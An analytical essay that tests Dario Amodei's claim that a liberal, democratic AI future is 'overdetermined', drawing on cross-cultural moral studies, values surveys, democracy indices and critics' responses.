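# Amodei's claim that a liberal, humane AI future is overdetermined

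## What Amodei claims, and what he does not

*Machines of Loving Grace* is a long essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published on his personal website in October 2024. Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, and he writes mostly about the dangers of AI. This essay instead covers its possible benefits, under five headings: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Near the end, he makes the broader claim that the good future he has described seems to him "overdetermined", and he argues that the ordinary moral intuitions behind it lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values.

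The essay assumes the existence of what Amodei calls "powerful AI", a term he prefers to "artificial general intelligence". He means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with all the tools available to a person working at a computer. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own. It has no body, though it can direct robots and laboratory equipment, and its owner can run millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay covers the five to ten years after such a system exists. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In a 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that it was likely to arrive if AI kept improving at its established rate for another year or two.

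### The closing passage

In "Taking stock", the last part of the essay, Amodei says he does not know whether the world he has described is realistic, and he thinks reaching it would take a great deal of struggle. He considers the vision radical because almost nobody expects it within a decade. He adds that some people may not want it, because it embodies "values and political choices that not everyone will agree with". Yet he also finds something "blindingly obvious" about it, something "overdetermined", "as if many different attempts to envision a good world inevitably lead roughly here".

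He then cites the Culture, the rich, free and egalitarian society of Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, and a blog post by Scott Alexander to support the idea that compassionate societies beat ruthless ones. He suggests that the Culture's values win because they are the sum of "a million small decisions that have clear moral force". He thinks fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to argue with and build on one another in a way that destructive impulses often don't. Within a few sentences, he moves from the thought that children shouldn't die of preventable disease to democracy and the rule of law. He writes that humanity was already heading there, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI offers a chance to arrive sooner.

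Four separate claims sit in those few paragraphs, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- People who try to imagine a good world arrive at roughly the same picture, even from different starting points. A wide enough survey of utopias, religious and political programmes and ordinary people's hopes could test this.
- The intuitions behind the picture accumulate. Someone who grants that their own child deserves medicine finds it hard to deny medicine to other children, and a society that has accepted the point tends to keep it. The evidence would come from moral psychology and from the history of norms.
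- History already tends towards liberal values, meaning individual rights, the rule of law, democracy and equal moral standing. This is a claim about the record of actual societies.
- AI can speed up the journey. Here the claim is causal, and it concerns a technology that did not exist when Amodei wrote.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. A historian might accept that there is a trend towards democracy but attribute it to trade or the outcome of two world wars, and hardly at all to moral intuition. A reader of Banks might think that every sensible utopia looks like the Culture and still expect humanity to end up under a dictator.

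### What is overdetermined

An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes or reasons, each enough by itself. The usual illustration is a man hit at the same moment by two bullets, either of which would have killed him. Amodei calls the vision overdetermined. If any one attempt to picture a good world were removed, the others would still produce the same picture. His use of "inevitably" fits this reading. He applies the word, softened by "as if", to attempts at imagining. Two paragraphs later, when he discusses where history is going, he withdraws it and claims only a tendency.

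Amodei gives little support for calling even the picture overdetermined. Overdetermination needs several routes that do not depend on one another, and he names only Banks, Alexander, and the old idea that the moral universe has an arc. Banks hardly counts as independent confirmation, since Amodei admits he found it hard to keep Banks out of his vision. Nobody in the passage starts from a religious, nationalist or Confucian ideal of the good society. A proper survey might still support part of his claim. *Convergence and Compromise*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, grants that people with very different worldviews agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, and that much apparent moral disagreement is really disagreement about facts. But it concludes that this is a reason to expect only very limited kinds of convergence. A lot therefore depends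 on Amodei's "roughly", because almost everyone wants a world with less malaria, but their pictures start to differ over who governs it and whether the governed can remove their rulers.

Many readers have taken the essay as a forecast, or something close to one. The South African outlet Daily Maverick (2024) called it "a roadmap to Utopia". *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right*, a post by daHIFI (2024) on the discussion site MetaFilter, introduced it as an account of how the years after powerful AI "will play out", and quoted the ending without the "overdetermined" sentence. The commenters mostly attacked the essay as a prediction. One asked who would pay for all this research and what their incentives would be; another thought a few selfish people would hold the power and use it for themselves. Those are good objections to the claim that the good future is coming, but they don't address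 the claim that people agree on what a good future is.

The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan, in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, go further and conflate two of the claims. They say Amodei thinks the Culture's values win because the Culture uses AI to cut short competition and violence while massively accelerating the shift to democracy. Amodei says the values win because they have moral force and draw people onto the same side. He brings in AI only afterwards, as a way to reach that outcome faster.

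Still, Amodei's wording makes it easy to mistake his claim for a forecast. He calls his statements "predictions", says he means them earnestly, and gives them a timetable of five to ten years. He also describes the Culture's values as "a winning strategy", which is a claim about what happens in the world. But readers who treat the claim as a forecast miss how much his confidence varies by subject. He is most confident about biology. He is less sure that AI can address inequality and economic growth, because human beings constrain economies in so many ways. He says his ideas for improving democratic government "may be unrealistically utopian" and that he lacks clear answers on work and meaning. The closing passage is about values and government, the subjects he is least sure about.

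A shared picture of the good does not make it likely, mostly because wanting the same outcome does not give anybody the means to reach it or a reason to move first. Two countries can both prefer peace to an arms race and still arm because each fears the other. Amodei gives another example in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 companion essay on the dangers of AI. He writes that there is so much money in the technology that even the simplest safety measures have trouble getting past the politics, and he calls this "the trap". People caught in it may still agree about what a good world would be. Other people want a different outcome, such as a ruler who values his own power above everything, and showing him that most utopias have no place for him does not refute him.

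A forecast would need a mechanism that turns shared ideals into outcomes. Amodei offers two possible mechanisms, the accumulation of intuitions and the drift of history. Each needs evidence of its own, which agreement among utopias doesn't provide.

### If everything goes right

Amodei describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right", and he repeats the condition in "Taking stock". One thing that has to go right is alignment, which means that the AI wants what people intend it to want. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks", which he sets aside. The essay is therefore not evidence about how likely alignment is. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he describes the earlier essay as "the dream of a civilization" that had already dealt with its risks.

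In his opening paragraph he makes a bolder statement, that the risks are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. How bold it is depends on what counts as a risk. If he means only rogue AI and terrorists with engineered viruses, then the good future happens by default once engineers and police have done their work. But he denies this in his section on governance, where he sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will favour democracy and peace by its nature, in the way he thinks it will favour health. If the risks also include dictators with drone armies, mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of wealth, all of which he lists in *The Adolescence of Technology*, then the statement is safe but nearly empty, because "risks" covers almost anything that could prevent a good future.

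The governance section is the gloomiest part of the essay. Amodei argues that AI can help both "good guys" and "bad guys", and that it seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, both tools of autocrats. If we want AI to favour democracy and individual rights, he writes, "we are going to have to fight for that outcome". He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". His plan is for a coalition of democracies to get ahead in powerful AI, secure military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that join it. He thinks AI might favour democracy everywhere only if democracies control the most powerful AI.

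Amodei's claim that humanity was already headed for democracy is compatible with his caveats up to a point. A tendency can work through people's efforts, and he says that past advances took sacrifice too. He also calls the historical link between development and democracy "a very loose trend", with frequent backsliding, so the tendency he has in mind is weak. His phrase "perhaps not even likely" is harder to reconcile with the claim, because if history leans towards democracy and AI merely hastens history, democracy should be at least likely. The two statements fit together only if AI might break the trend as well as hasten it, and Amodei believes it might. *The Adolescence of Technology* warns of regimes whose subjects could never overthrow them because the subjects would have no powerful AI of their own. That would be lock-in, a seizure of power that later generations cannot undo, and a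 slow statistical tendency towards democracy would have little effect afterwards.

So the claim that AI speeds up the journey has to be conditional. Amodei's wording just about allows this, since he says AI "offers an opportunity", and people can miss opportunities. The word "simply", which he puts before "offers", is much harder to defend.

Applying "overdetermined" to the outcome as well as the picture also raises a structural problem. An overdetermined outcome has more causes than it needs, but Amodei's route to a democratic future depends on several conditions all holding: AI must be aligned, democracies must get ahead, they must use their lead wisely, free information must get past the censors inside autocracies, and democratic governments must not turn the same tools on their own citizens (a point he stresses more in 2026). To illustrate with invented numbers, if any one of five independent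 causes is enough and each has a 20% chance of operating, the outcome arrives about 67% of the time. If the outcome needs all five of a set of independent conditions and each has an 80% chance of holding, it arrives about 33% of the time. Real conditions are not independent, and a civilisation wise enough to meet one might well meet the others. But the good future, as Amodei describes the way to it, is fragile, which is close to the opposite of overdetermined.

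His later writing still treats a good outcome as fragile but is much less reassuring. He lists autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and AI strategic advice as uses that "structurally tend to favor autocracies", though he still thinks the odds are good if people act decisively. *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes AI as potentially "the ultimate tool of autocracy" or, if the response is quick enough, the basis for stronger guarantees of liberty than any country has had. He again blurs prediction and value judgment once, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Industrialisation made feudalism impractical, he argues there, and powerful AI may likewise point "inevitably and logically" to democracy as the one system that can work "if humanity is to have a good future". The final condition makes this a claim about what would be good, although the feudalism comparison is about which systems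 survive.

### Historical necessity as a company's vision

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, thinks the slide is no accident. Barkett compares Amodei's essay with *The Intelligence Age*, a much shorter piece that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published a few weeks earlier, and finds the same rhetorical moves in both. Barkett calls one of them "teleological naturalization": the writer presents decisions made by particular firms and investors as the next step in a history that nobody chose. One of the main examples is Amodei's ending, which casts liberal democracy as the endpoint of universal moral intuitions, describes humanity as already heading there, and has AI make the destination clearer. Opponents of building the technology then look more like people resisting moral clarity than sceptics about engineering. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, a proposal to give every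 citizen an AI delegate that votes on legislation, is similarly suspicious of the governance section. Lavi quotes the line about having to fight and calls it true and inspiring, but then describes it as part of a campaign that serves the big technology companies.

Barkett anticipates the obvious reply that Amodei hedges constantly, and sets a fair test for those hedges. A hedge counts if it narrows the later claims, introduces real alternatives, or remains consistent with the rest of the text. Barkett applies this test to the essay's preface, where Amodei disowns grandiosity and then predicts a doubled human lifespan, and the preface does badly. The governance section does much better. Amodei does not expect AI to favour democracy unaided, so he treats democracy differently from health, names a resurgent authoritarian bloc as a real alternative, and proposes a geopolitical strategy that would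 otherwise be pointless. Barkett does not quote "perhaps not even likely", and emphasises "eternal 1991", Amodei's name for a lasting democratic upper hand after the Soviet collapse. Barkett says the essay ends by projecting liberal values as eternal, but the phrase comes midway through the governance section, as something the strategy "could optimistically lead to", and Amodei immediately warns how difficult that would be.

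Barkett's case is stronger when applied to the closing passage alone. That passage hedges little, moves from intuitions to institutions in a single paragraph, and mentions no alternative outcome. Someone who reads only the ending, as on MetaFilter, sees the outcome presented as necessary without the struggle to reach it. Barkett acknowledges that a study of two texts cannot show whether such readers are persuaded. The MetaFilter commenters mostly were not, though they were only a few dozen self-selected people. A claim can be true even if a firm has a commercial interest in it, and Barkett does not argue that Amodei is wrong about the future.

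The charge of false necessity applies better to Amodei's claims about the development of AI than to his claims about democracy. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he says that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable", and by 2026 he was writing that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". He does not describe this development as a statistical tendency or ask anyone to fight for it.

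## From shared intuitions to democracy

Amodei leaves some of his argument from intuitions to institutions unstated. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Almost everyone shares the basic intuitions of fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy.
2. These intuitions are hard to argue against.
3. They accumulate, while destructive impulses often don't.
4. Anyone who follows them through arrives at the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values.

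If all four premises hold, a species with these intuitions should tend to move towards liberal values. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because people can all agree that cheating is wrong and that neighbours should help one another, and still live contentedly under a king.

### Amodei's three examples

Amodei begins with the intuition that children shouldn't die of a disease we can prevent. From there, he writes, it is easy to argue that everyone's children "deserve that right equally", and not hard to argue that we should all band together to bring it about. Nobody needs persuading of the starting point, but "equally" is harder to justify. A mother who spends her savings on her own child's treatment and nothing on a stranger's isn't being illogical, and most people would think badly of her if she split the money evenly. To get from her attitude to a universal right, Amodei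 needs a principle of impartiality, that a child's claim to medicine doesn't depend on whose child it is, and he needs somebody to pay for the medicine.

His second example is punishment. Few people deny that those who hurt others unnecessarily should be punished, and he thinks it isn't much of a leap to punishments that are "consistent and systematic across people". The words "across people" matter here, because a law can be systematic and consistently applied yet punish the same injury differently according to the victim's rank. Under Hammurabi's code, written in Babylon nearly four thousand years ago, a man who blinded a nobleman lost an eye, while a man who blinded a commoner paid a fine in silver. Consistent punishment need not be merciful either, and one commenter under daHIFI's MetaFilter post thought Amodei's phrase could come to support "virtual hells".

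In the third example, Amodei says it is intuitive that people should have autonomy and responsibility over their own lives, then moves to democracy in the next sentence with no intermediate step. But control over one's own life is different from a share in controlling the state. For most of the colonial period, people in Hong Kong had a good deal of personal and economic freedom under a governor whom London appointed. Conversely, a citizen who is always outvoted has a say in government but may have little control over anything.

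All three examples need the extra premise that everyone counts equally. This is one of the liberal values that Amodei wants to derive, so the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. He could reply that impartiality is intuitive once somebody raises the question. The reply has some merit, since a person who says in public that only her own children matter will struggle to find a reason that other parents accept. But it makes the argument depend on whether anyone present would raise the question.

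### What sixty societies agree on

The best evidence for the first premise comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019). The paper starts from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, meaning situations in which both sides can gain. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard seven kinds of behaviour as good.

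To test it, they used a large archive of ethnographies and a stratified random sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics, and a third reader who didn't know the hypothesis checked the 1,426 that looked relevant. They found 962 observations of people judging one of the seven behaviours, and 961 of the judgments were favourable. The exception was from the Chuuk of Micronesia, where open theft could be admired as a display of dominance.

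| Behaviour judged good | Societies, out of 60 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 90% |
| Helping kin | 47 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 73% |
| Reciprocating | 43 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 58% |
| Being brave | 32 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 | 15% |

The missing societies reflect gaps in the record, and the researchers found no society that condemned any of the seven. Curry drew a strong conclusion, quoted in Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*: "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code."

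The study strongly supports one of Amodei's four intuitions, cooperation. It found fairness in only nine societies, but the true figure is surely higher because the coding was strict and didn't count general praise of sharing. The study didn't look for curiosity. In a comment published with it, the philosopher David Wong wondered whether the seven rules could accommodate autonomy at all.

Two of the better-documented rules, loyalty to one's group and deference to superiors, point away from liberalism, and they are as much a part of the shared code as fairness. Curry and colleagues counted favouring one's own group, going to war for it and avenging a dead relative as examples of cooperative behaviour. Their rule against theft covers stealing "from your group at least". They also noted that societies which agreed on respecting property differed over who could own what, and that in some places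 people could own other people.

The study couldn't measure how strongly people held each rule, or which rule won when two conflicted. The researchers had the impression that societies ranked the rules differently, with family ahead of group in some places and behind it in others. This is a serious gap for Amodei's argument, because most political disagreement is about ranking, and a caste society and Denmark could both accept all seven rules. Curry and colleagues suggest that rankings might change because fairness should matter more where people often deal with mobile strangers of equal status. That would help Amodei, though the cause would be a change in how people live, and the moral argument might only follow.

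Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, the best-known rival account, is at least as hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim. Haidt and his collaborators proposed five foundations of moral judgment: care, fairness, loyalty to the ingroup, authority and purity. They argued that political liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five. If they are right, the intuitions Amodei lists as basic to humans seem to be the ones that liberals in particular find basic.

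Curry and colleagues complain that the theory leaves out family duty, reciprocity, bravery and property, that it treats fairness and reciprocity as the same thing, and that its list is ad hoc. They also doubt that purity is a separate part of morality. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in another comment on their study, thinks this underrates how much people moralise sex and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues reply that people moralise disgust when it helps to solve a problem of cooperation, and they cite the expulsion of heretics and the avoidance of "unclean" castes. Loyalty and authority stay on the list whichever side is right.

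The second premise, that the intuitions are hard to argue with, is true mainly while they stay vague. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a shared pot of money. Neither player was against fairness, but each favoured the version that paid them more. The player who had done more work thought a split in proportion to work was fairer, while the other preferred equal shares.

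### Everyone's children

The step from caring about our own children to caring about everyone's was tested in practice within months of Amodei's essay. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze US foreign aid for 90 days, and it later dismantled USAID, the agency that ran most of that aid.

In *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025) studied 133 low- and middle-income countries. According to the summary in *USA’s exit from the WHO and freeze on USAID funds globally*, they linked high USAID funding to 15% lower mortality overall and 32% lower among children under five, and credited the agency with preventing 91 million deaths over two decades. They forecast that the USAID cuts would cause about 14 million more deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million children under five.

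*Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* cites other estimates. One forecast, which covers 93 countries and assumes that aid falls by 11% a year, is 9.4 million deaths, including 2.5 million young children. A separate analysis estimated that USAID had been preventing about 3.3 million deaths a year, somewhat fewer than the 4.3 million a year implied by the 91 million figure. All these estimates come from models, and the real toll depends on how much of the lost funding other donors and the countries themselves replace. But even if the forecast of 4.5 million child deaths is ten times too high, the cuts will still kill about 450,000 children.

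The aid cuts don't refute Amodei, who said only that the universal claim is easy to argue. The administration argued that the aid did not serve American interests, which is an appeal to group loyalty, one of the rules that Curry and colleagues found nearly everywhere. Hardly anybody defended the cuts by saying that foreign children don't deserve medicine. A government can therefore cut the budget without answering the moral argument.

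The case also gives some reason to doubt the third premise. Amodei describes moral gains as building on one another, but here a government undid in months what had taken decades to build. Still, the programmes' existence is itself evidence of moral gains, since for most of history no state spent money on keeping children alive on other continents, and one reversal in one country is compatible with a tendency. However, the intuition that one's own country comes first is old and respectable, and it persisted while the programmes grew.

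### Feuds and hierarchies

Feuds accumulate, although Amodei says that destructive impulses "often" do not. One killing gives the victim's family a duty to kill in return, which then gives the first killer's family the same duty. Curry and colleagues cite ethnographic surveys which found that 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, and that of 168 societies, 90 regarded vengeance by the kin group as legitimate and 38 made it a moral imperative. People in a feud are often acting on moral values of loyalty to kin, reciprocity and bravery. Arms races between states build up in much the same way.

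Amodei can fairly answer that feuds and arms races consume people and money, so the participants have a reason to stop, and in many societies they have settled for compensation. Hierarchies are a harder case for him. A family with rank can acquire land, leave it to its children, and use the income to influence the rules about rank. Each step can seem decent to the people taking it (leaving property to one's offspring is on Curry and colleagues' list of ways to help kin), and a successful hierarchy produces the wealth that maintains it. The third premise is therefore more plausible for violence than for domination, which democracy has to replace.

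### Fair, cooperative and undemocratic

A one-party state could vaccinate every child, recruit its officials by examination and punish theft the same way whoever the thief is. It could also leave people free to choose their jobs, spouses and hobbies. Its leaders could plausibly claim fairness and cooperation, and they could fully meet Amodei's first two examples, even though citizens could not remove their leaders from power.

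Some real governments have come close to this. North (2025), in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay*, points out that many countries that raised their people's wealth and wellbeing were quite or very authoritarian, including two or three of the East Asian economies that Amodei holds up as models of growth. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after getting richer, but one party has governed Singapore since before independence. Amodei himself says that trade and wealth "very much didn't" liberalise China.

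North's deeper objection is to Amodei's hope that AI could help citizens reach consensus. North thinks politics is mostly a way for conflicting aspirations to coexist without violence and without consensus. If that is right, values that "pull everyone together onto the same side" are a strange foundation for democracy, because people need elections most when they are on different sides. The Culture is also an odd example of democracy, since superintelligent Minds largely run it. Continuations' *machina deus*, a blog post on religious longing in writing about AI, interprets Amodei's essay as expressing a wish to submit to gods.

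A better argument for the step to democracy combines an intuition with a fact about rulers. Rulers whom nobody can remove tend sooner or later to favour themselves, so a promise of fair treatment is unreliable unless the people who depend on it can enforce it. This seems right, and it makes democracy a safeguard for the other values, but it also makes the case for democracy depend on the balance of power. The economist Herbert Gintis, in a third comment on the 60-society study, argues that early human politics was egalitarian because lethal weapons allowed any man to kill any other in his sleep, so leaders had to persuade. On that account, our taste for autonomy is real and very old, but it prevailed because the strong were vulnerable. A ruler with automated police and soldiers would be much less vulnerable.

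### Brock's objection

In January 2026, while discussing unemployment at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei told the editor-in-chief of the *Wall Street Journal* that "ideology will not survive the nature of this technology. It won't survive reality." In a transcript Chiang published in *Read With Me*, Amodei says that government will need some role in a displacement this large and that technological reality is about to force our ideas to change. He expected support for such measures to become bipartisan.

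Brock (2026) replied in August with *The Post-Ideological Pose*, whose subtitle invokes David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher. Hume observed that writers on morals slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. Brock argues that, likewise, no fact about AI can settle who should bear the cost of mass unemployment. Brock grants that disruption on this scale would force some political response, but argues that it would not force the one Amodei favours. Wage insurance and retraining belong to a particular liberal tradition, and people from other traditions might want public ownership of the models or a moratorium on deploying them.

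This is a good objection to the Davos remark. It fits the 2024 essay less well, because that argument starts from moral intuitions and so includes an "ought" from the beginning. Hume is also an awkward source for the objection, because he thought that morality rests on a feeling nature has made universal in our species, and Curry and colleagues say their results prove him right. Brock's point that necessity "can constrain the agenda without dictating the answer" does still apply to the essay, because the example of the two players and their pot of money shows that the same is true of fairness.

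Amodei's best reply is that his claim doesn't need a proof. He speaks of "a million small decisions", and an intuition that cannot settle any one of them might still make each one slightly more likely to go the liberal way. Suppose a society makes a thousand independent decisions, each with a 52% chance of going the liberal way. The chance that most of them do is about 89%, and with ten thousand decisions it is nearly certain. On this reading, neither Hume's gap nor the fact that clever people can resist every step undermines his claim.

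The reply is strong enough that the argument can't be dismissed, but the arithmetic works only if small decisions lean liberal on balance, which the 60 societies can't establish. Loyalty and deference influence small decisions too. The arithmetic also requires the decisions to be independent and of similar size. The decision to close USAID outweighed thousands of smaller ones by doctors, officials and voters, and the kind of lock-in Amodei fears would make the rest of the million decisions irrelevant.

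## Whether the world's values are converging

If a society's small decisions lean liberal on balance, history should show a trend towards liberty, and Amodei thinks it does. North loves the Whig account of history as a long advance towards liberty, but suspects that the advance has stalled. Which of them is right depends on the starting date and on whether one counts countries, people or opinions.

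### The long record

In 1800 slavery was legal in much of the world and very few people could vote. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, the United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil in 1888, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it. Women gained the vote in New Zealand in 1893 but not in Switzerland until 1971. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's latest yearly survey, counts 36 democracies fifty years ago and 87 at the end of 2025 (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that most of the remaining governments pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago.

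Opinions seem to have moved as well as laws. Since 1981, World Values Survey researchers have asked representative samples in dozens of countries the same questions and placed each country on two scales. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion and authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put physical and economic security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and having a say. As countries industrialise and then move into knowledge work, they generally shift towards the secular and self-expressive ends. Because governments can change laws without changing what people believe, this evidence about beliefs is the best Amodei has.

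### Further apart since 1981

Moorhouse and MacAskill add in a footnote to the Forethought essay that values may not be converging at all. They cite *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), in which Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed the same survey. The paper covers 406,185 respondents from the 76 countries that took part at least twice between 1981 and 2022, and the 40 questions about values that appeared in every round. For each question, Jackson and Medvedev measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread.

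The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about personal freedom and obedience, rising by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest round, the figures were 18% and 49%. Values also moved apart among 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so the result did not come from new countries joining the survey. In those 33 countries, the increase came between the 1990s and the 2000s, and values moved no further apart after that.

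This counts against value convergence, meaning people with different moral views coming to hold the same ones, but it counts less against Amodei's claim, which is about the direction of change. On a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), Canada's average rating of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between 2000 and 2020, while Hong Kong's rose from 0.29 to 0.44. The gap widened by half, yet both places became more tolerant. If some countries simply liberalise earlier than others, we would expect values to diverge for a while and then converge again.

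Several findings count against that hopeful reading. Average support for these freedoms stayed flat in Asia and Africa, where about three quarters of humanity live. Poverty doesn't explain why Hong Kong lagged, since its income per person was about the same as Canada's and both roughly doubled over those twenty years. Wealth went with distinctively liberal values in Europe, but the researchers found no such link in Asia or Africa. They also found that neighbouring countries were growing more alike, which suggests that values are converging on several regional sets.

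However, Amodei's vision doesn't require anyone to approve of euthanasia. Ghanaians have come to share values quite unlike Sweden's, and Nord and colleagues still class Ghana as a democracy. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not vetted the study and warn that any such measurement depends on which values one picks. The study shows that the world has not been converging on Western social attitudes, but it doesn't settle whether people everywhere might come to want courts and elections.

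### Democracy since 2003

The V-Dem Institute measures courts and elections more directly. It uses ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to give each country a liberal democracy score between 0 and 1. Nord and colleagues report that the average across countries peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen by 10%, to its 1995 level. The population-weighted average peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has since fallen by 30%, to its 1978 level.

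| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people living in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share living in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 | 44 |
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |

The 74% depends heavily on where V-Dem draws the line between democracy and autocracy. India, with about 18% of the world's people, holds contested elections but counts as an autocracy, and counting it as a democracy would lower the figure to about 56%. The average scores, which don't depend on any such line, also fell. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, observes that the present decline is slower and usually less violent than twentieth-century declines.

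Whether there is a tendency depends on the starting date. The gains since 1800 are enormous, but the average person has made no net gain since 1978, because the fall after 2003 cancelled the earlier rise. Amodei allowed for backsliding when he called the trend loose, and two decades of decline don't erase the gains since 1800. The American case should worry him more, because it shows that institutions can decay while a population's values become more liberal. North Americans have grown steadily more liberal in the values survey, yet Nord and colleagues put American democracy back at its 1965 level, mainly because power has shifted to the presidency.

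### What drove the trend

If the long trend is real, whether it would continue after powerful AI depends on what caused it. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss three possible causes in the Forethought essay, and they think none gives much reason to expect the trend to continue.

Luck may have played a large part. If China had industrialised first, they suggest, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian. This possibility most undermines Amodei's wording, since an outcome that depended on one war was not overdetermined. It is also the hardest to test, because countries copy and conquer one another, so the spread of democracy to dozens of them is closer to one observation than to dozens of independent ones.

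The needs of industrial economies may also explain any convergence. Liberal and egalitarian societies may have spread because they got richer, but that advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value.

People and governments also conform under pressure. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church said he had received a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Britain pushed many countries into giving up slavery, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war. A count of abolitions therefore overstates how many societies rejected slavery on their own. But people in Britain had to want abolition first, and many of the campaigners wanted it on moral grounds. The other countries also did not bring slavery back once British power faded, so force may explain why abolition spread but not why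 it lasted.

Moorhouse and MacAskill have a more general worry about hindsight, which is that this history seems to lead towards our values because it produced them. They compare this to the writer Douglas Hofstadter's image of a man on a beach at sunset who marvels that the glittering line on the water points straight at him. Meanwhile, some things that many moral views count as terrible have grown. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Much moral progress came about because slaves, women and colonised peoples organised and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and people might design digital minds that never complain.

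### Whether reflection would bring people together

Amodei says AI will "make the logic starker and the destination clearer", which assumes that people who think harder will see the same destination. Today's agreement on health, wealth and autonomy seems to support this assumption. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate goals can all want them now. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying desires matters will both fund a hospital. If each had the technology to redesign human life, the first might aim at endless undifferentiated bliss, which the second would find close to worthless.

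They compare moral reflection to a walk. People who set off from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. If each person's views drift at random, the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. The model assumes that nothing pulls the walkers in any particular direction, which Amodei would deny. If good arguments pull them even weakly towards one place, they stay within a limited distance of it. That place is then an attractor, a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points.

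The argument over whether such a pull exists becomes a dilemma about the nature of morality. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, true whatever anyone thinks. Antirealists deny that such facts exist.

If moral realism is true, careful thinkers may well come to agree, but people may not welcome the truth. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to strike most people as weird, even alien. Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. In that case, people might prefer not to find out, as many avoid lectures on how much they should give to charity. Other philosophers think a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong and not care, in which case everyone might learn the truth and carry on as before.

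If antirealism is true, the gap between morality and motivation shrinks, because what is good depends on what a person would want after reflecting in a way they endorse. But then nothing ensures that different people will reach the same conclusions. They start from different intuitions and disagree about what counts as a good argument and how far to stray from their first opinions. Even two people who became strict utilitarians would converge only if they agreed on which experiences were best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had.

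The antirealist half of the dilemma is a convincing argument against exact agreement but a much weaker one against rough agreement. People with similar brains and needs could disagree forever about the best possible experience and still all object to torture. The realist half relies on a guess that moral truth is alien. Equal rights for women would have seemed alien to most people in most centuries, yet many came to accept them within a lifetime, including plenty of men who stood to lose by it.

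### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill demand so much agreement because they think the best futures are a very small target, as they argue in Forethought's companion essay, *No Easy Eutopia*. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, living on Earth or beyond it and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little. They argue that even this might be worth only a small fraction of the best future humanity could reach.

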